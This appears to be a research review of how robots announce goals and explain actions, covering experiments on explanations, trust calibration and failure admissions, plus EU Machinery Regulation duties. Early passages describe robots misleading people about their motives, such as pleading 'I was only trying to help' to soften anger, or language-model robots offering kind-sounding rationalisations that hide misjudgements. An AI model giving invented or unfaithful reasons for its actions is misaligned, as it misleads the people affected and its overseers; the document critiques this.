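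### "I'm just trying to help"

A robot can also mislead people about its motives. Arnold and colleagues imagine a robot that hurts someone and pleads that it was only trying to help. The robot is asking the injured person to judge it by a good intention. If its software contains no rule or goal about helping, it had no such intention, and the plea serves only to make her less angry.

People use this kind of language about machines all the time, but a robot that uses it about itself gives the impression of reporting something that only it can know. Dennett's chess player, who assumes that the program is trying to win, is describing the program from outside and can drop that description if it stops being useful.

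Arnold and colleagues accept that an idiom such as "I'm sorry" may be harmless, but for "helping" they want a clear, shared standard that the robot can refer to and that its software can account for. In their example, a robot refuses to answer a question because helping is not allowed during a test. The word is acceptable there because it refers to a rule that actually stopped the robot from answering.

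By this standard, a robot running LIMP could say "I'm trying to help you move the toy", because it is acting on a formula that came from the user's request. A delivery robot that has only a destination and a set of traffic rules could not truthfully tell a pedestrian that it was trying to help her. It could say that its company uses it to bring people food, since that describes the purpose of the deployment without claiming any intention towards her. Before a vision-language-action model could truthfully state a goal, its designers would have to show that its movements change when the goal in its text changes.

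Robots that use large language models make the problem harder, because they can produce a kind-sounding reason for anything. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, argue that the explanations these robots generate after acting can act as "performative rationalisations" that hide the model's built-in assumptions. They give the example of a robot that says "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable". Its model may have learned mostly from people without autism or similar conditions, and may therefore have mistaken an autistic person's way of looking or speaking for discomfort. They did not test this argument in an experiment.

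The robot in the example may have faithfully stated why it moved away: it had classified the person as uncomfortable. But it misjudged her, and the considerate wording makes the mistake harder for her to challenge. If the robot said "I moved back because you looked away from me", it would report what it observed without interpreting her feelings, and she could reply that she often looks away when she is listening.

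## Effects of stated purposes on understanding, trust and performance

A robot may state its plan accurately without helping the listener. She may already know the plan, misunderstand the statement, or spend more time listening than she saves. Studies of whether such statements help often mix four different outcomes.

When a delivery robot at a kerb announces that it is waiting for the green signal, a pedestrian may feel better informed and may correctly predict that the robot will move when the light changes. Her trust may also become better calibrated, meaning that she relies on the robot where it is reliable and keeps clear where it isn't. She may cross the road sooner or more safely. Researchers can use a questionnaire to measure whether people feel informed, as Gyevnar and colleagues did for their traffic clips. Researchers need questions with right and wrong answers to measure prediction,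 a system that sometimes makes mistakes to measure calibrated trust, and a task that people can do well or badly to measure performance.

### A pancake robot and rescue drones

Winikoff's program shortens an agent's explanation by comparing its action with a foil, an alternative action. He also tested these contrastive explanations on adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses. The participants read about a pancake-making robot and search-and-rescue drones. For each system, they read three short scenarios describing a situation and what the system did. One group also read a full explanation of each action, another read a contrastive explanation, and a third read no explanation.

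In one scenario, the robot mixed the batter by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it did not have a mixer.

After the three scenarios for each system, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in it. These are the median scores out of 5:

| System | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
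|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drones | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two figures because Winikoff reports the medians for full explanations inconsistently. Where he compares full explanations with contrastive ones, the median is 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drones. Where he compares full explanations with none, these figures are swapped. One version must be wrong, but full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way.

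People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who read full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drones). Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with none, so Winikoff's test does not support the statement in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none.

After each scenario, participants also said whether the system had done what it should, and on this measure full explanations did do harm. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less confident of this than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). In one, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. In the other, a drone with a low battery has agreed to guide a rescuer but heads for a charging station. The drone's full explanation included the statement that it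 had received no new requests and did not mention the rescuer, which may have made a sensible decision look like an oversight.

#### Problems with the comparison

Some of the explanations had faults unrelated to their length. In the other two drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanations said it was guiding a rescuer. The contrastive explanations didn't mention the task, so part of their advantage for the drones may come from avoiding this error. The pancake explanations had no such error, so the result for the robot is better evidence.

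Winikoff removed 30 people who had failed at least one of two attention checks, which is routine. He then removed another 27, a fifth of those who remained, because their answers to a single question about trust differed too much from their answers to the longer questionnaire. He selected these 27 by their answers about trust, which he wanted to compare, after they had read the explanations. They may have been careless, but if one type of explanation made people's trust less consistent, removing them could have changed the result.

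Other measures showed little difference between the two types of explanation. Participants rated both about equally for quality and level of detail. Those who read contrastive explanations thought they understood the system better than those who read full ones in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result by luck about 26% of the time. When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the last two.

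Participants in this experiment did not watch a machine, predict what it would do or decide whether to rely on it. The systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was the right response, but the experiment could not show whether an explanation would help people notice a bad decision. The introduction had already told participants that the robot makes pancakes, so adding "I want to make pancakes" to an explanation could hardly have helped them.

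Winikoff describes a driving experiment by Omeiza and colleagues (2021) that compared contrastive explanations with ordinary answers to "why?". The two groups did not differ significantly in understanding, but those who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This makes sense, since deciding who is to blame usually involves asking what else the driver could have done.

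### Showing a robot's goals while it moves

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether people could correctly describe what a robot was doing. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches an area for people. Its software ranks six "drives", or possible goals, by priority. For example, one makes it roam, another makes it back away from obstacles, and a third makes it check whether a heat source is a person. Sensor readings activate a drive, and a higher-priority drive can interrupt it. A display showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted the active one.

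In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself in a pen for at least three minutes. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know which group they were in marked the answers.

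| Measure | Video, no display | Video with display | Science centre, no display | Science centre with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display made people's descriptions much more accurate in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and 0.0013). In the online experiment, it hardly changed how well people felt they understood the robot's objective, so a questionnaire about that feeling would have missed the improvement. Two thirds of those without the display said they understood the objective, although their descriptions were mostly wrong.

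Even with the display, some people with science or engineering degrees still thought that the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, and one wondered whether it was going to throw something into a bucket. The display included labels such as "Detect Human", so some of the better answers may have come from reading the labels. Such labels would still be useful to a visitor who wants to know what the robot is for, but Wortham and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict its next move.

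A screen helps only people who can see it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud instead, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the display did.

### Working with a robot that explains itself

Better understanding does not always improve performance. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested understanding and performance in the building game Minecraft. A player and a simulated robot had to put up a house from 89 pieces as fast as possible. The robot could gather materials and make some parts, but only the player could build. The player could always see the game from the robot's point of view.

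The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the game that ended in an action. It could explain itself with a short status message that gave only the result, or with the full decision tree, which also showed the questions and highlighted the robot's path through them. Both explanations were faithful because they came from the rules the robot used.

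In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each type of explanation and ten minutes with none. The game stopped every two minutes for a short test. The explanations did not affect how well people knew what was happening, probably because they could already see it. Both types helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next or in a different situation.

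Another 30 people then played the game, each with all three versions of the robot. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the status message than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. Experts were significantly slower with an explanation, and slower still when the screen also showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing.

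The decision tree was the best explanation for helping players predict the robot, but it slowed experts down and did not speed up the other group. Players still rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, so a company that relied on these ratings would choose the decision tree even for its experts.

The groups were small, and Paleja and colleagues divided participants into novices and experts after seeing their building times, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated. Even the novices had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Someone new to both the task and the robot might need more help, or have less attention to spare for it.

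### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

To test whether trust is well calibrated, researchers have to include cases where the machine is wrong. Several experiments do this in a simulated control room, where an operator chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. A program called the Recommender proposes one as Plan A, and the operator can accept it or choose Plan B. The best vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and conditions such as a thunderstorm can affect all three.

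Researchers call it misuse when an operator accepts bad advice and disuse when she rejects good advice. Suppose the Recommender is right in 75 of 100 missions. An operator who accepts everything gets 75 missions right without judging any of the advice. An operator who accepts 70 of the 75 good recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 bad ones gets 85 right. Calibrated trust requires accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, both at high rates.

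In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions each with advice from a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted time, fuel and discovery, which roughly describes its goals. In the other half, it also showed how the Recommender had calculated its scores, which outside factors it had included and their predicted effects. With this extra information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported less mental effort and more trust.

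The display that showed only the program's goals produced poorer results in this experiment. Gegoff, Tatasciore and others left such a display out of an earlier experiment because previous studies had consistently found poor results with it. An operator already knows that the program is trying to pick the best vehicle, but she needs to see its calculation to find a mistake.

That earlier experiment, described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), also varied the Recommender's accuracy. It was right in 65% of missions for some of the 193 participants and in 90% for others. One display showed the Recommender's scores for each vehicle, and a more detailed one also showed how it had calculated them. People using the less accurate Recommender tended to reject good advice, but the detailed display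 removed this tendency. The detailed display did not help people using the more accurate version, who tended to accept its rare mistakes.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a system less closely when it is usually right. If so, they may stop reading its explanations and miss one when they need it most. Similarly, a pedestrian may stop looking at a delivery robot's display after the robot has given way to her every morning for a year. She may then not see a message that it won't stop.

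More information can also make people too willing to accept advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two earlier experiments, extra information made people more inclined to accept advice, whether good or bad. It improved their judgement overall, but more by helping them accept good advice than by helping them reject bad advice. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more information became worse at telling good advice from bad.

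Simply stating confidence did not solve the problem. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so there was no overall gain. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern. Telling people beforehand about simple features of how a program worked substantially improved their joint performance with it, but giving them its confidence case by case did not.

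#### Trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires cannot replace these tests. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found only a modest correlation between how much people said they trusted a program and how often they followed it. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, trust may also not predict whether people notice a system's mistakes.

People's reported trust in a machine depends heavily on how well it works. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 142 studies with 7,458 participants. A robot's performance correlated at 0.60 with people's trust in it, compared with 0.27 for the person's own ability and 0.22 for traits such as a general tendency to trust. In Winikoff's study, participants' general trust in technology correlated at 0.52 with their trust in the pancake robot and 0.38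 with their trust in the drones. They had only read about these machines, so they had little else to base their trust on.

### Robots that announce or admit a failure

When something fails, people have a practical reason to want an explanation, because they may have to fix it. LeMasurier and colleagues compared warnings in advance with explanations afterwards, and also tested whether people could identify what had gone wrong. They showed 186 people online videos of the one-armed robot Fetch, which had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. An experimenter sabotaged the task in three different ways, and each participant saw all three, each with a different kind of message.

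The simplest message was "I could not complete my task." After a failure, the robot could also name the failed step, for example by saying that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect one. In the advance version, the robot said which problem it had found and that this would stop it from continuing. The table shows the share of people who chose the true cause from a list.

| What had gone wrong | Plain message | Explanation afterwards | Warning in advance |
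|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The explanation afterwards was sometimes misleading. When the bin was empty, 52% of people who heard it wrongly concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% of those who heard the plain message. The robot had correctly reported the step that failed, but "I could not detect a screw" suggests a problem with its camera. A worker who believed this might clean the lens instead of refilling the bin.

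People were confident in their answers even when they were wrong. Their average confidence was 5.2 out of 7 after the plain message and 6.0 after the advance warning. Trust in the robot rose from 3.66 to 4.08 with the explanation afterwards and to 4.47 with the warning.

The warnings came earlier and also contained better information, so the experiment can't show how much the timing contributed. A robot that discovered the empty bin only after a failed attempt could presumably have told people about it just as clearly.

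#### Admitting a mistake in person

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles in a laboratory with TIAGo, another one-armed robot. Each person took turns with the robot to place plastic puzzle pieces on a printed outline. In three of the six puzzles, the robot failed by design. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding the piece.

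After a failure, the robot responded in one of three ways. It said nothing; it apologised that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing; or it named the mistake, apologised and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected the mistake.

Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failure, and 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grasp it, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. The vague message worked about as well as the specific one, even though it left the repair to the person. Because the specific message came with a repair, the experiment can't separate the effect of naming the mistake from the effect of fixing it.

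Silence also led one participant, who saw a piece in the wrong place, to begin to think they had misread the puzzle. Others did not know whether to help. If the system briefly admits its mistake, people know that they read the puzzle correctly and whether to help.

There was no benefit when the robot said that it had frozen. Many participants had taken the pause for processing time, and the robot told them it was a fault. Tabatabaei and colleagues write that the message reduced trust, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their result suggests that a robot need not report every short delay that resolves itself.

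It is debatable whether people should trust a robot more because it admits a mistake. A robot that notices its own failures needs less supervision, and in that sense deserves more trust. But the questionnaire measured how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled people thought the robot was, and the robot with the vague message was no more skilled than the silent one. Some of the extra trust may have been goodwill towards a polite robot.

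#### Apologies and promises

An apology alone may achieve little. *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024) compared six types of explanation for a robot's navigation, which people rated on trust, satisfaction, likeability, understandability, usefulness and situation awareness (knowing what is going on). Explanations that cited a constraint on the robot did well on all these measures, while apologetic ones did badly. In the puzzle experiment, the apology always came with an admission that something had gone wrong, and the admission may have been what helped.

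A promise to do better is riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation of the failure. In another experiment they cite, the robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than if it had said nothing. A promise states a goal, so a robot should make one only if something in its software or maintenance will change.

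### Why explanations sometimes fail to help

Winikoff suggests that length explains his results, since a long or complicated explanation may reduce confidence in a system. His evidence for this is weak, because people did not find full explanations significantly too long or too detailed compared with contrastive ones. The Minecraft experiment supports the idea better, because novices worked faster with a short phrase than with a decision tree, even though both came from the same rules.

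An explanation may also contain nothing new. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which participants were less likely to follow the recommendations of a health app for children with diabetes when the app explained them. The researchers suspected that the children already knew what the app told them. Prior knowledge could also explain why restating a goal did so little for the readers of the pancake scenarios and the operators in the control room. These results may therefore not apply to a passer-by, who may not know the robot's goal.

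Whether explanations add to people's workload is harder to assess, because the experiments had conflicting results. Explanations slowed the Minecraft experts, but the more detailed displays in the control room sped up decisions and reduced mental effort. The difference probably depends on how much work the information saved. The operators had to compare the vehicles anyway, and the display did part of the calculation for them. The Minecraft experts already knew how to build a house with a helpful partner, so the explanation was one more thing to look at. An explanation also helps more if people can act on it, as the joystick users could when they saw that a robot arm had guessed the wrong target.

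#### When trust ought to fall

Sometimes an explanation lowers trust because it reveals a real fault. If a robot says it is crossing the road because it has detected no traffic, but a pedestrian can see a van coming, she should trust the robot less. Researchers who measure only average trust would count this drop as a failure of the explanation.

A better measure compares trust in a reliable robot with trust in an unreliable one:

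gap = trust in the reliable robot − trust in the unreliable robot

An explanation improves calibration if it widens the gap between people's trust in a reliable robot and their trust in an unreliable one. Suppose people rate the reliable robot 5 out of 7 and the unreliable one 4, and a fluent explanation raises these ratings to 6 and 5.5. Average trust has gone up, but the gap has halved, so people are worse at telling the two robots apart. Winikoff's systems were always right and the puzzle robot failed on a fixed schedule, so neither experiment could measure this gap.

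Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance*, came closer. They collected real test results for 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle to the fridge, from published work on robots that learn many different tasks. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. In an online study with 112 people, participants read a request and received up to four pieces of information:

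- the robot's estimate of how often it would succeed;
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail;
- how often it had succeeded at a similar task;
- how it had failed at a similar task.

They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. (The "estimates" were really test results that the researchers presented as estimates, which ensured that they were accurate.)

People's trust and confidence rose and fell with the single success rate they had read, as calibrated trust requires. Every kind of information made people feel better informed, success rates more so than descriptions of failures. But participants also valued the descriptions because they learned from them what to watch for. If a robot says it may pick up the wrong bottle, for example, its owner knows to check the label, which she would not learn from "I succeed 80% of the time."

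### Laboratories, web surveys and public places

Very little of this evidence comes from people who met a robot while going about their day.

| Study | Setting | People | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | Online, written scenarios | 104 | Ratings |
| Wortham and colleagues | Online video | 45 | Accuracy of description |
| Wortham and colleagues | Robot in a science centre | 55 | Accuracy of description |
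| Paleja and colleagues | Online, recorded game | 48 | Understanding and prediction |
| Paleja and colleagues | Live computer game | 30 | Building time and ratings |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Simulated control room | 131 | Use of good and bad advice |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Simulated control room | 193 | Use of good and bad advice |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | Online videos | 186 | Identifying the cause, and ratings |
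| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Robot in a laboratory | 54 | Ratings |
| Sheidlower and colleagues | Online, real test data | 101 after exclusions | Ratings |
| Sheidlower and colleagues | In person with a robot | 14 | Information needs |

Of these 961 people, 123 were in the same room as a physical robot, and 55 of those were in a public building. Even those 55 had accepted an invitation to sit and watch a robot in a pen, with researchers present. The students in the control-room experiments averaged about 20 years old, and the Minecraft builders were all between 18 and 23. The research includes few older people or wheelchair users, who may have the most trouble with a robot on a pavement.

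Results from video studies may not carry over to the street either, since people understood Schreiter and colleagues' robot less well in a museum than on video.

Studies also rarely check whether explanations match the machine's internal reasoning. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, involving robots or language models, of how people and machines interpret each other's beliefs and intentions. None of the eight checked for this match, and only two reported at least 100 participants. In the Bristol and Minecraft experiments, though, the displays came directly from the software that chose the robot's actions, so participants who understood the robot better had a better understanding of how it actually made its choices.

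None of the experiments in the table recorded what a passer-by did after a robot stated its goal, such as whether she waited, walked around it or looked for help elsewhere.

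## Laws and standards that ask machines to announce their actions

From 20 January 2027, European Union law will require some machines to state their plans to the people who work with them. The duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines in the EU and replaces a 2006 directive. In a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, the EU gives a reason for the change: newer machines depend less on human operators, can learn new actions and may work in unstructured places such as building sites.

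The regulation originally gave 14 January as its starting date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) corrected this to 20 January, as does the consolidated text of 29 May 2026. Some sources still give the old date, including a Cyprus News Agency report from October 2026. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January, so robots that announce nothing will remain in use for years.

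### The wording of the duty

Point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machinery to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to tell operators comprehensibly about its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why".

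The wording allows a machine to answer "why" with either the purpose of its action or the mechanism that produced it. It also doesn't explicitly require the stated reason to be the real one. A machine that led an operator into danger with a false announcement would probably breach other safety requirements, but one that gave a harmless invented reason might not.

The duty appears under the heading "Ergonomics", in a list of principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Arnold and colleagues had the broader aim of letting people hear a plan in time to object to or change it.

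#### "Where relevant"

The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks and is the first to decide whether the duty is relevant. A requirement applies only if the corresponding hazard exists in the conditions the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. For example, a self-adjusting machine in a locked cage may have nobody to inform while it runs.

If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the regulation requires only that the design come as close as possible. The maker of a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model might rely on this provision, because the reason the model generates for a movement may not be what caused it.

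#### "Self-evolving"

Neither the regulation's general definitions nor those in Annex III explain "self-evolving". A narrow reading would cover only machines that continue to learn while in use. Some of the wording supports this reading, since the rules on control systems mention a machine's "learning phase" and the risk assessment must cover intended changes in the machine's behaviour during its lifetime. A wide reading would cover any machine whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if its neural network never changes after it leaves the factory. A robot that receives a retrained network from its maker every month is a borderline case, because its behaviour evolves but the maker causes the change.

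Under the narrow reading, a robot that plans with fixed written rules, as in ShopWorld, might be exempt because it doesn't learn, even though it can compute a faithful reason for its actions. The duty would then apply mainly to robots whose reasons are the hardest to extract.

### What a bystander can expect

Annex III defines an operator as anyone "installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving" a machine. This includes cleaners and repair technicians as well as the person who gives the machine its tasks. An exposed person is anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, the area in or around a machine where there is a risk to health or safety. A pedestrian in a robot's path is therefore an exposed person but not an operator, so the duty to communicate planned actions doesn't cover her.

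She does have other protections under the regulation:

- The duty to respond appropriately applies to "people", not only to operators.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on its risks.
- An unsupervised machine must give a sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people.
- Measures against dangerous contact and psychological stress must suit spaces that people share with a machine without working with it.

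An authority could perhaps use the last of these to argue that a robot must sometimes show where it is going, because walking past an unpredictable robot is stressful. The text doesn't include this requirement explicitly.

The rules on movement signals are uneven. If nobody can check that a machine's danger zone is clear, and the machine can't keep itself from starting while someone is there, it must give a warning before it starts and leave people time to get away. For mobile machines, this rule applies only to reversing. Remote-controlled machines that could hit or crush someone must either signal their movements or protect people in some other way. A robot might therefore need a signal when a distant driver steers it forwards, but not when it makes the same movement by itself.

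These rules might have helped Emily Ackerman little. The danger to her in Pittsburgh came from the traffic, so it is debatable whether she was in the robot's danger zone. In another recital, the European Union explains that the regulation covers road vehicles that do not need type approval (the official certification of a vehicle model), but not the risks of their travel on public roads. Some delivery robots may be vehicles of this kind.

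Some other robots are outside the regulation. It excludes machinery specially designed for police purposes. It also excludes many household appliances, probably including a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi, but it is less clear whether a humanoid such as NEO counts as one.

### Limits on information, and records of decisions

Point 1.7.1.1 requires the information needed to control a machine to be unambiguous, easy to understand and not so plentiful that it overloads the operator. Manufacturers must also try to avoid making operators concentrate for long periods to monitor a machine. These requirements fit the evidence that long explanations can slow people down.

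Under the regulation, information on the machine should preferably be in symbols rather than words. An arrow can show a left turn, but few symbols could explain that the robot is turning because another aisle is crowded. Any words must be in a language that users can easily understand, which each member state determines.

Under point 1.2.1, self-evolving machines must also be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of the software that performs their safety functions. The manufacturer must ensure that this data remains available for one year. The record should cover a robot's decision to stop because its software detected a person, but it need not cover an ordinary choice between two routes.

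The records exist only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured passer-by no right to see them. It also doesn't require the machine to record what it announced. A manufacturer that also stored the announcements could check whether the stated reasons matched the recorded decisions, and so could an authority investigating an accident.

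### Technical standards for complying

Manufacturers often show that a machine meets European requirements by following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body develops at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for standards on self-evolving machinery and autonomous mobile machinery, as well as work on ergonomics, including interfaces and communication between people and systems. The most urgent standards were due by 20 January 2026. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation, although its safety requirements would apply in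 full.

Older standards will fill only part of the gap. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 standards written for the old directive. The Commission plans to relist them under the new regulation, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) reported that the first batch was due in the third quarter of 2026. A manufacturer could follow a restricted standard for a robot's brakes and still have no agreed method for how the robot should announce its actions.

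In September, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the latest safety standards for industrial robots to the list of standards under the old directive, but it also repealed the whole list, effective 20 January 2027.

Until new standards appear, manufacturers have to work out the details themselves. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, consider the state of science and technology. The expert group is drafting a non-binding guide with a part on AI.

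Outside checks may also miss the announcements. If a machine uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, the required assessment by an independent testing organisation covers only the systems that perform that function. The assessors could confirm that a robot detects people reliably without reading the messages on its screen.

The requirements will probably grow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, which took effect in July 2026, instructs the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, such as software that performs a safety function in a machine. These requirements come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and must apply by 2 August 2028. They include clear information for the organisations that use the systems and effective human oversight, but neither is the same as telling a passer-by what a robot will do next.

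### IEEE 7001 and lights on automated cars

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, has a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. It rates transparency from 0 (none) to 5, with separate scales for different groups of people. The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

1. The user receives written information, such as a manual with example situations.
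2. The user can also practise with interactive training material.
3. The user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief answer at once.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to what the user needs.

IEEE 7001 has a separate scale for the general public and bystanders, which covers more basic matters, such as whether people can recognise that a machine is autonomous and find out what data it collects about them. The standard therefore treats bystanders as entitled to information in their own right. The Machinery Regulation does not do this for planned actions.

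The scale for users also doesn't match the European duty exactly. The regulation concerns planned actions, but a robot can meet level 3 by explaining an action afterwards, without having announced it. The ShopWorld robot could answer some level 4 questions, but it too answered only when its owner asked. IEEE 7001 is not a harmonised European standard, so following it gives a manufacturer no presumption of compliance.

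The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval law, so its duty to communicate planned actions doesn't apply to robotaxis covered by that law. Road-vehicle rules determine which lights these cars must or may have. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise exterior lights that show when its cars are driving themselves. SAE International, an engineering association, recommends a blue-green colour for this purpose. A pedestrian who knows the colour can tell that the car is in automated mode, but not whether it will give way to her.

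### A delivery robot in a warehouse

Suppose a wheeled robot carries boxes from warehouse shelves to loading bays. It learns during use when each aisle is crowded and changes its routes accordingly, so it is self-evolving even in the narrow sense. Four people might need information about it.

| Person | Status under the regulation | What they should probably receive |
|---|---|---|
| A packer who loads the robot and sends it off | Operator | Its destination and next movements, with reasons |
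| A technician who frees a jammed wheel | Operator | Why it stopped and whether it is about to move |
| Someone who watches the robots from a distant desk | Supervisor | Its position and movements, and alerts about danger |
| A visiting lorry driver who crosses the floor | Exposed person when near the robot | Safe behaviour and any required warnings, but no statement of its plan |

If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor must also get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. The machine must not be able to run while this function is off.

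For the packer, a small screen on the robot would probably be enough. When she sends the robot off, the screen could show "To bay 6 by aisle 3. Aisle 2 is busy." If the robot stopped on the way, the screen could show "Waiting for person ahead." Each message gives an action and a reason in a few words. An arrow on the floor or on the robot could show the next turn to other packers too far away to read the screen. To avoid overloading people, the robot should change the message only when its plan changes, and show more details only if someone asks.

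A flashing light alone would probably not satisfy the duty, because it shows that the robot is active but not where it is going or why. A general description of the robot's routes in the manual would not be enough either, since the manual could not include a route the robot chose that morning.

A robot may not have the reason for its own action. For example, the software that directs a fleet may stop one robot at a junction so that another can pass, but send it only the command to stop. The robot can display "Waiting for another robot" only if the software also sends the reason. The regulation treats machines that work together as an integral whole as a single machine, so the manufacturer of the whole system should plan for this from the start.

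Without a harmonised standard, the manufacturer's best evidence would be a test with warehouse workers, including some who read little of the local language. The manufacturer could stop the robot at various points and ask the workers what it will do next and why. The regulation sets no pass mark for such a test, but the results would show whether the messages are comprehensible, as point 1.1.6(g) requires.

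The lorry driver has no right to know the robot's route, but he would still benefit from the arrow if the manufacturer puts it where someone outside the packing area can see it.
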